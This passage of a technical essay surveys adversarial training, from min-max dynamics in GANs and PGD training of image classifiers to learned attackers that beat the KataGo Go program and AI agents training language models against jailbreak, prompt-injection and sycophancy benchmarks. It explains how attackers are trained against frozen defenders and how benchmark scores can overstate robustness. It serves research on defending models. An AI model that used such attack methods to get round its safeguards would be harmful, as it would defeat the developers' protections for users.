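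Alternating steps have another advantage, which is that their average converges. Each attacker step adds η times the current θ to ψ. Over t steps the values of θ therefore add up to the total change in ψ divided by η, and

average θ = (last ψ − first ψ) / (ηt)

Since ψ stays roughly between −1 and 1, the average θ after 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 is at most about 0.01. A developer who averaged all the defenders would get a nearly perfect defender, although the latest one might be as bad as the first. The same formula holds for simultaneous steps, but ψ can reach 145 after 1,000 steps, so the average θ can reach 1.45.

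Averaging works here because V is linear in θ. Against any fixed attacker, the harm with the averaged defender equals the expected harm with a saved defender picked at random. Neural networks, including language models, are not linear in their parameters, so averaging their parameters does not guarantee this equality.

Gidel and colleagues also studied an older method called extrapolation. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the point they reach, and then apply those gradients from the original point. In this game, each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1, the distance shrinks to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps, which is almost exactly the inverse of its growth under simultaneous steps. The method needs two gradient calculations per update, but a variant that reuses the gradient from the previous trial point needs only one.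 On a standard set of small images, these methods improved two measures of image quality by 4–6% over an earlier GAN.

### A penalty on the attacker

One can also make the pair settle by charging the attacker for large values of ψ. Suppose the attacker maximizes θψ − γψ²/2, where γ sets the size of the penalty. The defender's rule stays the same, and the attacker's becomes

rate of change of ψ = θ − γψ

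Whether the pair now settles depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix that turns (θ, ψ) into its rates of change. The real part of an eigenvalue gives growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives rotation. Without the penalty the eigenvalues are ±i, which means rotation with neither growth nor decay. With it they solve λ² + γλ + 1 = 0, so

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1)

For any positive γ, both eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the two parameters approach equilibrium. If γ is also below 2, the eigenvalues have imaginary parts and the parameters spiral inward.

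Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, say these imaginary parts distinguish games from minimizing a single loss. With a single loss, the corresponding matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and there is no rotation. They also found the game θψ inside a small Wasserstein GAN with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator. There it links the generator's mean to one of the discriminator's coefficients, and simultaneous gradient steps diverge for the reason given above.

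Worst-case harm can rise and fall repeatedly as the game approaches equilibrium. With γ = 0.2 and the usual starting point, the distance from equilibrium never increases, yet worst-case harm drops from 1 to 0, climbs back to 0.73, drops to 0 again and climbs to 0.53. Each peak is lower than the one before, but a developer who stopped training near a peak would release a much worse defender than an earlier checkpoint. With γ = 2 or more, θ no longer overshoots, and worst-case harm falls steadily.

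Whether the pair settles also depends on the step size η. With simultaneous steps and γ below 2, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − ηγ + η², on average over the spiral, so the pair settles only if η is smaller than γ. At η = 0.1, for example, the pair settles with a penalty of 0.2 but spirals out with a penalty of 0.05.

In the Dirac-GAN ψ is the slope of the discriminator, so the penalty on ψ is a gradient penalty. Mescheder and colleagues generalized it to two penalties for ordinary GANs:

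R1 = γ/2 · average over real samples of (steepness of D)²

R2 = γ/2 · average over generated samples of (steepness of D)²

Both push the discriminator's slope toward zero. The penalties that Fedus and colleagues tested pushed it toward 1. That is wrong at equilibrium, because a sloping discriminator would push the generator away from the data. Mescheder and colleagues found that a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty of that kind did not converge on the Dirac-GAN. They acknowledged that people had used this method successfully on images, which their analysis did not explain.

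They proved that GANs with R1 or R2 converge locally, meaning that training reaches an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and uses small enough learning rates. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the equilibrium discriminator is zero everywhere near the data, and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data. It also assumes that the loss and the set of equivalent solutions meet some smoothness conditions. The theorem allows data that lie on thin surfaces, as images probably do, whereas an earlier proof for GANs without a penalty required distributions with some density over the whole space. In experiments on large sets of images, GANs without a penalty quickly collapsed to a narrow range of outputs, while R1 kept training stable.

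Training can diverge even when it has been proven to converge from a close enough start. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built R3GAN, which uses a loss that scores each generated sample against a real one. They proved that training with this loss does not always converge without a penalty, but that it converges locally with R1 or R2, under assumptions like those of Mescheder and colleagues. They then trained a small network on images with 1,000 distinct types. With R1 alone, training diverged early, and changing γ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. With both penalties, training was stable and the network produced all 1,000 types. Training with the classic GAN loss and both penalties was also stable, but the network produced only 693 types.

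Huang and colleagues suggest that the guarantee did not help because the networks are nowhere near equilibrium early in training. A powerful discriminator penalized only on real data can then become extremely steep on generated samples. The proof led them to a useful kind of penalty, but they needed the experiment to learn that one penalty was not enough. The final R3GAN, with both penalties and a modern architecture, scored 2.75 on a standard measure of distance from real face images, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a well-known earlier GAN of similar size.

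### A faster attacker

If a fully trained attacker makes the defender improve steadily, an attacker that learns faster than the defender might work almost as well. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result for GANs whose two networks have separate learning rates. They showed that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by making a small change on its own.

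The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Both learning rates must shrink toward zero, with the generator's shrinking faster, and the gradients must change smoothly, which excludes networks built from the common ReLU units. The random errors in the gradients must average zero and have limited variance, and the parameters must stay bounded. The most demanding assumption is that, for each fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a solution that moves smoothly as the generator changes, and that the generator in turn settles against that moving solution.

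The game θψ does not meet this last condition. If ψ is limited to between −1 and 1, the best attacker jumps from 1 to −1 as θ passes through zero. If ψ has no limit, there is no best attacker unless θ is zero. Mescheder and colleagues found that training the two players at different speeds did not help in the Dirac-GAN. In the game θψ, if the attacker learns k times as fast as the defender, kθ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair keeps going around an ellipse instead of a circle.

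With ψ limited, a faster attacker does help the defender. The attacker quickly reaches ψ = 1 and stays there until θ crosses zero. From then on the pair follows the ellipse kθ² + ψ² = 1, on which worst-case harm never exceeds 1/√k. If the attacker is 100 times as fast, worst-case harm stays at or below 0.1 after the first crossing, so the defender can be reliably good even though the players never settle into an equilibrium.

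Adding the penalty repairs the broken condition. The attacker's best response becomes ψ = θ/γ, at least while |θ| is no larger than γ, and this changes smoothly with θ. Against an attacker fast enough to stay at its best response, the defender follows the slope of

max over ψ of (θψ − γψ²/2) = θ²/(2γ)

This number depends only on θ and falls steadily to zero. In this limit, which requires both the penalty and the fast attacker, the game does behave like the descent of a divergence.

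### Games with no equilibrium, and cycles that attract

The results so far assume that an equilibrium exists. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that some GAN games have none. In their example, the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation above 1, in one or more dimensions. The generator starts from bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, which it can shift and reshape but cannot stretch, so its samples are always too narrow. The original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator has no equilibrium in this case. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved similar results for two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, one of them only in one dimension.

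In one dimension, for example, the generator with the lowest divergence has the right center and the greatest spread allowed. The best discriminator against it rates samples far from the center as more likely to be real, because the data are more spread out than the generator's samples. The generator can then gain by shifting all its samples in one direction, away from the right center, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

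The result depends on the generator's limits. If the generator can match the data exactly, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that their Wasserstein GANs can also have an equilibrium without an exact match, when the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce. A defender that has to stay useful may resemble a generator whose output is too narrow to match the data, because it cannot block every attack at once. Developers would then have no general guarantee that a single attacker and a single defender exist for training to settle on.

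Mixed equilibria are easier to guarantee. Barnett proves that one exists whenever both players choose from closed and bounded sets of parameters and the payoffs are continuous. But the players would have to pick whole networks at random. A single network with random outputs does not count, so a defender that followed such a strategy might be a collection of models. The theorem also does not imply that gradient training would find such an equilibrium.

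Training can also settle into a cycle where an equilibrium ought to be. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, made a small change to the game above:

V(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

Here ε is a small positive number, x minimizes and y maximizes. Near the center, the new term pushes y away, which is the reverse of the penalty on ψ. Further out, its fourth-power part dominates and pushes y back. On a circle of radius r, the net outward push is proportional to the average of y² − y⁴, which is r²/2 − 3r⁴/8. This is zero at r² = 4/3, or a radius of about 1.15. Pairs inside this circle drift outward and pairs outside it drift inward, so both end up cycling around a loop, and the two gradients are never both zero at any point on it.

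Extrapolation solved the game θψ, but it gets trapped in this loop, as do simultaneous and alternating steps. The average over the whole run can settle at a point that isn't a solution. Another of their examples has a good, stable solution, but a repelling cycle surrounds it, so noisy training that starts outside the cycle will almost never reach it.

These theorems assume that step sizes shrink toward zero slowly enough for training to keep moving, and that gradient noise averages zero and has limited variance. They also assume smooth gradients and updates that do not keep pointing outward when the parameters are large. Simulations with constant steps and with Adam, the optimizer most GANs use, also produced such cycles. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether the cycles occur in real GANs and do not present them as the main reason GAN training fails.

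### Rotation in real GANs

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for rotation in working GANs. They trained non-saturating GANs and Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty on a mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on small color photographs. For each run, they computed the largest eigenvalues of the updates at the best-performing parameters. They also measured the angle between the updates and a straight line from the starting parameters to the best ones, at points along that line. The updates would point toward the end of the line if training only attracted the parameters to it, and would be at right angles to the line if training only rotated them.

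The image GANs showed both attraction and rotation, and eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. Most of the end points were stable, meaning that small disturbances die out when both networks keep learning. But none of these points was a local Nash equilibrium, because the generator could still have lowered its loss if the discriminator had been held fixed. The generators still produced good samples. The measurements cover only the neighborhood of one chosen point in each run, so they are evidence of spiraling near a solution, not of a whole run that circles.

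Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three kinds of GAN on two sets of images for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminators and trained the generators for 10,000 more. If the GANs had reached an equilibrium, the generators' loss could not have fallen. In all six cases it fell rapidly, and the images lost all their quality. Before the freeze, each generator had stayed in place because its discriminator responded whenever it changed.

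Farnia and Ozdaglar built this response into a weaker kind of equilibrium. Before scoring a pair, they let the discriminator improve, at a cost equal to the squared size of its change. Applied to θψ, with no limit on ψ, this gives

max over new ψ of θ · (new ψ) − (new ψ − ψ)² = θψ + θ²/4

The defender's loss now includes a penalty for how much the attacker could gain by a small move, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. In Wasserstein GANs, the generator closest to the data provably always belongs to an equilibrium of this kind. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap (2021)* uses this equilibrium as a general notion of convergence. It becomes the Nash equilibrium when the penalty on changes to the discriminator is very large, and with no penalty the discriminator always plays its best response.

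### Estimating the duality gap

Grnarova and colleagues proposed tracking exploitability, also called the duality gap, during training. On the circle it never drops below 1, so it shows the pair is not near equilibrium even at the quarter-turn, where the defender looks perfect. On the inward spiral it goes to zero.

Calculating the gap requires training a new opponent as the best response to each frozen network. Reusing the networks already in training would mean subtracting V(x, y) from itself, which gives zero at any stage of any run.

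It also matters where those opponents start. At the three-eighths point in the table, θ is −0.71 and the current attacker has ψ = 0.71, left over from when θ was positive. Suppose a tester copies this attacker and trains it against the frozen defender with steps of size 0.1. After five steps it reaches only ψ = 0.35 and a harm of −0.25, which makes the defender look safe. A fresh attacker that starts from ψ = 0 reaches a harm of 0.25 in the same five steps. The true worst case is a harm of 0.71, which the fresh attacker reaches in 15 steps and the copy in 25. Both attackers eventually find the worst case in this game, but a neural network can get stuck before it does, so a tester has reason to try several fresh attackers from different starting points.

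Apart from random error in measuring V, the estimated gap is a lower bound on the true gap. A search that misses the best discriminator makes the first term too small, and one that misses the best generator makes the amount subtracted too large. A large estimate therefore proves that the pair is not at equilibrium. The frozen-discriminator experiment proved this about its pair with new generator training alone. A small estimate may mean that the pair is close to equilibrium or that the search was weak. If a game has no equilibrium, no pair can have a true gap of zero, however good its generator is.

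A developer who plans to release only the defender needs only the search for new attackers. At the quarter-turn, that search would correctly find no harm, because the whole gap of 1 comes from what the defender could gain against the current attacker. A quarter-turn later, the same search would find a harm of 1. The developer therefore has to run it on the exact version that will be released, since a good result for an earlier checkpoint may no longer hold.

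## Attacker and defender training before language models: image classifiers and Go programs

Searching for new attackers takes a lot of computation when each attacker is a neural network. For image classifiers, the search takes little enough computation to run before every training step, because each attacker is only a small change to one picture. A change too small for a person to notice can still make a classifier mislabel the picture. One network correctly labeled 95.2% of ordinary test photographs but only 3.5% of photographs altered in this way.

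### A fixed target for image classifiers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured that drop and proposed a fixed target for training against it. Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker may add any change δ from a set S. Training should then minimize

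ρ(θ) = average over images (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

S usually limits the change in each pixel value to a small amount ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

This ρ is a worst-case harm, with the changes in S as the class of attackers. These attackers have no parameters and carry nothing over from one classifier update to the next. For each image, the training program starts from a random change within S and takes a few gradient steps (seven for CIFAR-10) that raise the loss, staying inside S. This search is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The program then updates the classifier with one gradient step to lower its loss on the altered images, and starts the search again.

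To see how close the search comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs found many different changes, but the losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They acknowledge that a change with a much higher loss could still exist where gradient steps rarely lead.

### Danskin's theorem

The case for this kind of training rests on Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. For a single image, write φ(θ) for the largest loss that any change in S can cause. If the loss is smooth in θ and only one change δ* causes that largest loss, then

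gradient of φ(θ) = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed

The worst change shifts as θ changes, but near a maximum this shift barely affects the loss, so the defender can ignore it. A small enough step against this gradient lowers φ, which doesn't depend on the attacker, so the defender can train on the current attack as if it were ordinary data. Of all the ways to train two sides against each other, this comes closest to steady improvement on one fixed measure of safety. The same happens in the game θψ when a developer fully retrains the attacker before every small defender step.

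The condition that δ* is unique matters more than it seems to. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that dropped it, claiming that any worst change gives a direction that lowers φ, even if several changes tie. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample. A simple case shows what goes wrong. Suppose the defender has two parameters, u and v, and only two attacks exist:

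loss from attack 1 = 1 + u + 2v

loss from attack 2 = 1 + u − 2v

At u = v = 0, both losses are 1. If the defender takes a gradient step of size η against attack 1, u becomes −η and v becomes −2η. The loss from attack 1 falls to 1 − 5η, but the loss from attack 2 rises to 1 + 3η. The worst-case loss therefore rises for any step size η > 0, even though the attacker solved its problem exactly. Lowering u alone would have reduced both losses.

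Adversarial training tends to produce such ties, because lowering the loss from the worst attack stops helping once another attack is equally bad. Latorre and colleagues designed an update based on the correct reading of the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 it made classifiers robust faster early in training. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, two very common components. They say current theory can't explain this result.

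### Training fully against each attack

Danskin's theorem covers only small steps, because after a large one δ* is out of date. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies the extreme case, in which the attacker and defender take turns playing exact best responses. The defender is a linear classifier that labels each input +1 or −1 using a weighted sum of its features. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε.

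Suppose a feature is slightly informative, with an average of 0.01 times the label, and ε is 0.02. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it by 0.02 against the label, making its average −0.01 times the label. The best classifier for the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature by 0.02 toward the label, making its average 0.03 times the label, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the classifier never converges if it has enough features like this and a strong enough penalty on large weights.

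The game does have an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes the feature's average zero. The feature then carries no useful information, so the classifier ignores it. The defender can also reach this classifier without taking turns with the attacker, by putting the formula for the best attack into its own loss and minimizing the result. A weight w on the feature then brings an average benefit of 0.01·|w| and a penalty of 0.02·|w|, so the best weight is zero.

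Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one strong feature. The strong feature agreed with the label 70% of the time, and the attacker could not disguise it. Training the attacker and the classifier in turns produced a classifier that was 100% accurate without an attack and 0% accurate under attack. Minimizing the worst-case loss directly produced one that was 70% accurate in both cases.

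Another of their experiments suggests why PGD training avoids this failure. On handwritten zeros and ones, they varied the number of gradient steps the defender took against each frozen attack. With one step, as in PGD training, taking turns worked about as well as direct minimization. With two steps, accuracy under attack was about 10 percentage points lower than with one, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. A developer who collects a batch of jailbreaks, trains a model on them until it stops improving and then collects the next batch is closer to the multi-step version that fails. Keeping the old jailbreaks in the training data should reduce the swings, though.

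### Weak attacks and mistaken objectives

For a neural network, PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem still applies, because the local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region S′, so the defender's step lowers the worst-case loss for an attacker confined to S′. This is correct for a single step, but S′ can change at the next step, so the argument does not show that any one quantity falls throughout training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also constructs a case in which a suboptimal attack gives the defender a zero gradient, so training stops.

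Mądry and colleagues also measured the effect of training against an attack that is much too weak. They trained three versions of the same large network, one on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, one on images altered by a single gradient step, and one on images altered by seven-step PGD. The table shows the share of test images each version classified correctly.

| Training images | No attack | One-step attack | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
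|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The version trained on the one-step attack did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues explain that the attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can overfit to them. This version did best of the three against the one-step attack but had no robustness against PGD. Training against a strong attack can also fail when the defender is weak. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, which is the equivalent of a language model refusing every request.

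An attacker can also search thoroughly for the wrong thing. PGD raises the loss, but users care about errors. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, showed how the two come apart. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can bring about one of two outputs:

- Output A gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, and its loss is −log 0.11, or about 2.21.
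- Output B gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The classifier is wrong, and its loss is about 0.71.

An attacker that maximizes the loss chooses A and fails to cause an error. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximize the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the correct one. This margin is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. Measured in probabilities, it is −0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, so the attacker now chooses B. The defender still minimizes the ordinary loss, because the loss is an upper bound on the error rate and lowering it limits how many errors are possible. Raising that bound, as the attacker had been doing, doesn't guarantee any errors. The game is no longer zero-sum, but the defender now learns from inputs closer to the true worst case.

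Attackers of language models face the same difficulty when they learn from a judge's score, because a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more harmful answer.

### Robust overfitting

Mądry and colleagues reported that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, and they took this as evidence that training was solving the min-max problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and also measured the error on attacked test images. That error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, about 100 passes through the data, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every image dataset they tried.

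| Images | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Training lowered the objective ρ averaged over the training images but raised its average over all the images the classifier might be given, which is a different problem from cycling. In ordinary image training, continuing for too long rarely does this much damage.

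The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early. A newer method called TRADES had a reported error of 43.4% against the same kind of attack, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Plain PGD training did just as well when stopped at the right moment, and TRADES itself reached 50.6% error when run to the end. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had therefore come from the choice of checkpoint. Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best checkpoints, so the lowest error figures are slightly too low. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and penalties on large weights did no better than stopping early. Extra unlabeled images helped at some checkpoints, but the results varied widely from one checkpoint to the next.

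Robey and colleagues blame the mistaken objective for the loss of accuracy under attack late in training. When they trained a network with PGD, its accuracy under a 40-step attack fell from 45.91% at the best checkpoint to 39.45% at the last one. With their margin-based attacker, accuracy fell only from 45.22% to 45.00%. The best checkpoints are about equally accurate, so the benefit of the margin-based attacker is that the network loses little accuracy afterward.

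That result is encouraging but does not settle the cause. The margin-based attacker searches separately for each wrong label, nine on CIFAR-10, so it is more thorough as well as better aimed. The training comparison also covers only one type of network on one set of images. The 2025 paper *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* still treats the problem as open, and reports that a related family of training methods, designed to withstand shifts in the data, overfits in the same way.

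### Image robustness in 2026

Image classifiers have become much harder to fool since 2017, but the robust ones are less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary classifiers. One of the strongest CIFAR-10 models gets 93.6% of test images right without an attack and 75.28% right under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, when each pixel value may change by at most 8 out of 255. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% right without an attack. The 2017 figure of 45.8% came from a less demanding test, so the real improvement is probably larger than 30 points, but the robust model still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. Across the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the comparison, accuracy under attack averaged 53.44%. Without an attack, these models were about 7.6 points less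 accurate than the same or similar networks trained normally.

Scores also vary with the details of the test, even when everyone uses the same battery of attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested models with three of the four attacks on a fixed quarter of the images, and its scores were about half a percent higher than the leaderboard's.

The image researchers had advantages that developers of safeguards lack. The set S is small and exactly defined, and a few gradient steps search it fairly well. Nobody needs to judge the outcome, because a tiny alteration doesn't change the correct label. A language model's attackers can type anything. They can't improve a sentence by arbitrarily small steps, and a judge has to decide whether each attack worked. A trained attacker model is therefore much further from the exact maximum that Danskin's theorem requires. In both settings,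 though, robustness trades off against ordinary performance, and researchers may be tempted to judge a defender by the attack it trained on.

### Go as a test with an exact judge

Go programs allow a cleaner test of learned attackers. The rules decide who has won, so no judge can inflate or deflate the attacker's success rate. The game is exactly zero-sum. It is also finite, and both players can see the full state of the game, so it has an equilibrium in which neither needs to randomize. Making a program robust also doesn't conflict with its purpose, which is to play well against every opponent.

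*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human on average, but earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games, mostly by capturing a large ring of its stones. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it, and people can easily learn to defend against the trick. If training could make any system robust, KataGo looked like a good candidate.

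Tseng and colleagues trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. In each round they first trained the defender, starting from its previous version. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go. They stopped when its win rate leveled off. Then they froze the defender and trained the attacker against it until the attacker won most games or used up its computing budget. The attacker could query the defender's network without limit but had no access to its parameters.

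The results depend heavily on how much the defender searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues measure this in visits, which are steps in the search through possible continuations. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

| Attacker facing the final defender | Share of games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Attackers from earlier rounds | a low single-digit percentage |
| Ninth-round attacker | 90%, and still 42% at 65,536 visits |
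| New attacker, trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 visits |

The ninth-round attacker had used 26% as much computing power as the defender. The new attacker, which started from an early checkpoint that had never played any of the intermediate defenders, used less than 5%. Both won with variants of the original trick. The variants differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find them all about equally easy to handle. The defender had evidently learned to recognize particular rings but not the general danger.

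Tseng and colleagues also played every attacker against every defender, and the results show no sign of the circling in the game θψ, where old attackers become effective again. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and the attackers beat earlier defenders. The defender's training data included games from every previous round, which probably kept it from forgetting how to beat old attackers. Both sides therefore improved against the opponents they had already met, but training did not approach an equilibrium, because a new attacker could always gain a great deal.

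The scores within the run were misleading too. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the attackers did relatively badly against their own defenders, so a developer who stopped after the eighth round could have concluded that the defense was starting to hold. But the ninth-round attacker, which trained for longer, beat those defenders as well. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

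The training made the program harder to attack. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker's progress stalled at 4%, and a second new attacker, which started from a later checkpoint, also failed at that visit count. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high visit counts. Still, the ninth-round attacker shows that even 65,536 visits did not make the defender safe.

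### KataGo's own defenses

KataGo's developer had meanwhile been training the public version against the same attack. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, started from handwritten positions that resembled the attack. The resulting version defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the December 2023 version. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, the new attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

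In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attacker to the training data. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the version of May 2024. The program did not necessarily get worse between December and May, because the two win rates come from different attackers. Each is a lower bound on the program's weakness, and the 27% against the December version may be well below what a better attacker could have achieved. Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December program to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits, although it did less well when the program searched longer.

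Using a different type of neural network did not help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a transformer, the architecture behind language models, in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The program lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it, even at 65,536 visits. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never see the positions that expose its mistakes. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the defender while attackers are still learning to beat it. No later study appears to have produced a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

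Tseng and colleagues argue that open-ended applications will probably be harder to defend than Go, but the failures of superhuman Go programs don't prove that safeguards for language models must fail too. A Go program is worse off in one respect, because it has to make a move in every position, while a language model can pass a suspicious request to a separate filter or decline to answer, at the risk of over-refusal.

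The computing power needed to find attacks may matter more for safeguards than the win rates. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. A defender needed little computing power to learn to beat any one fixed attacker. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, and that the way to build that collection is to make finding attacks take much less computing power.

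## Training a language model against fixed attacks and fixed benchmarks

Developers of language models already have large collections of attacks. Public safety benchmarks contain hundreds of harmful requests, many disguised with jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, and come with a judge to score the responses. A developer can train a defender to do well on these benchmarks without training an attacker.

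Let B(d) be the average harm that defender d allows on a fixed set of attacks. Like worst-case harm, B(d) depends only on the defender, but a developer can compute it in minutes. No opponent can undo an improvement in B(d), so the circling in the game θψ cannot occur. If the developer always keeps the best defender so far, B(d) never gets worse, apart from measurement noise, but attacks outside the set may still work.

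### AI agents that climb safety benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended this approach considerably in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by having AI agents do the research. They studied ten failures, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had earlier described an agent in *A3* that also reduced sycophancy and one kind of jailbreak.

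For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then proposed a training method and wrote the code. A monitoring model rejected code that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Accepted code trained a small target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents could see which benchmarks were used for scoring but not the test questions.

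The measure of success is the "safety headroom closed":

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its headroom. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. The scoring program also rejects any method that clearly damages general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following.

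For jailbreaks, the target was Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and the benchmarks covered three styles of attack. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that the best of 152 methods closed 67% of the headroom. According to Anthropic, the results for the ten failures ranged from 26% to 96%.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. Seven of the ideas were for jailbreaks. The best of these closed 10% of the headroom, and the agents passed it after 14.5 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the comparison favors the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. The comparison does show that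 a score a program can compute is useful in practice, because an agent that costs about $4 an hour can test one idea after another against it.

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, which for jailbreaks was StrongREJECT. The jailbreak method still worked on a different model 1.8 times the size. The larger models for other failures were up to 4.7 times the size. The final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which another language model invents a new scenario and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

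None of the reported tests used an attacker fitted to the trained model. The StrongREJECT test used a fixed benchmark. Petri's auditor can react to the model's answers during a conversation, but Chen and colleagues did not train it against that model. Their results are good evidence that the training reduces harm from new attacks that are not fitted to the model, but they did not measure worst-case harm.

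### The choice of benchmarks

The agents' success depended on having several benchmarks. In a follow-up experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each worked on a single benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks it had not trained for. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams. In a similar experiment on prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that the model processes), the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on its own benchmark, but the figures for two other benchmarks were −11.9% and 2.0%.

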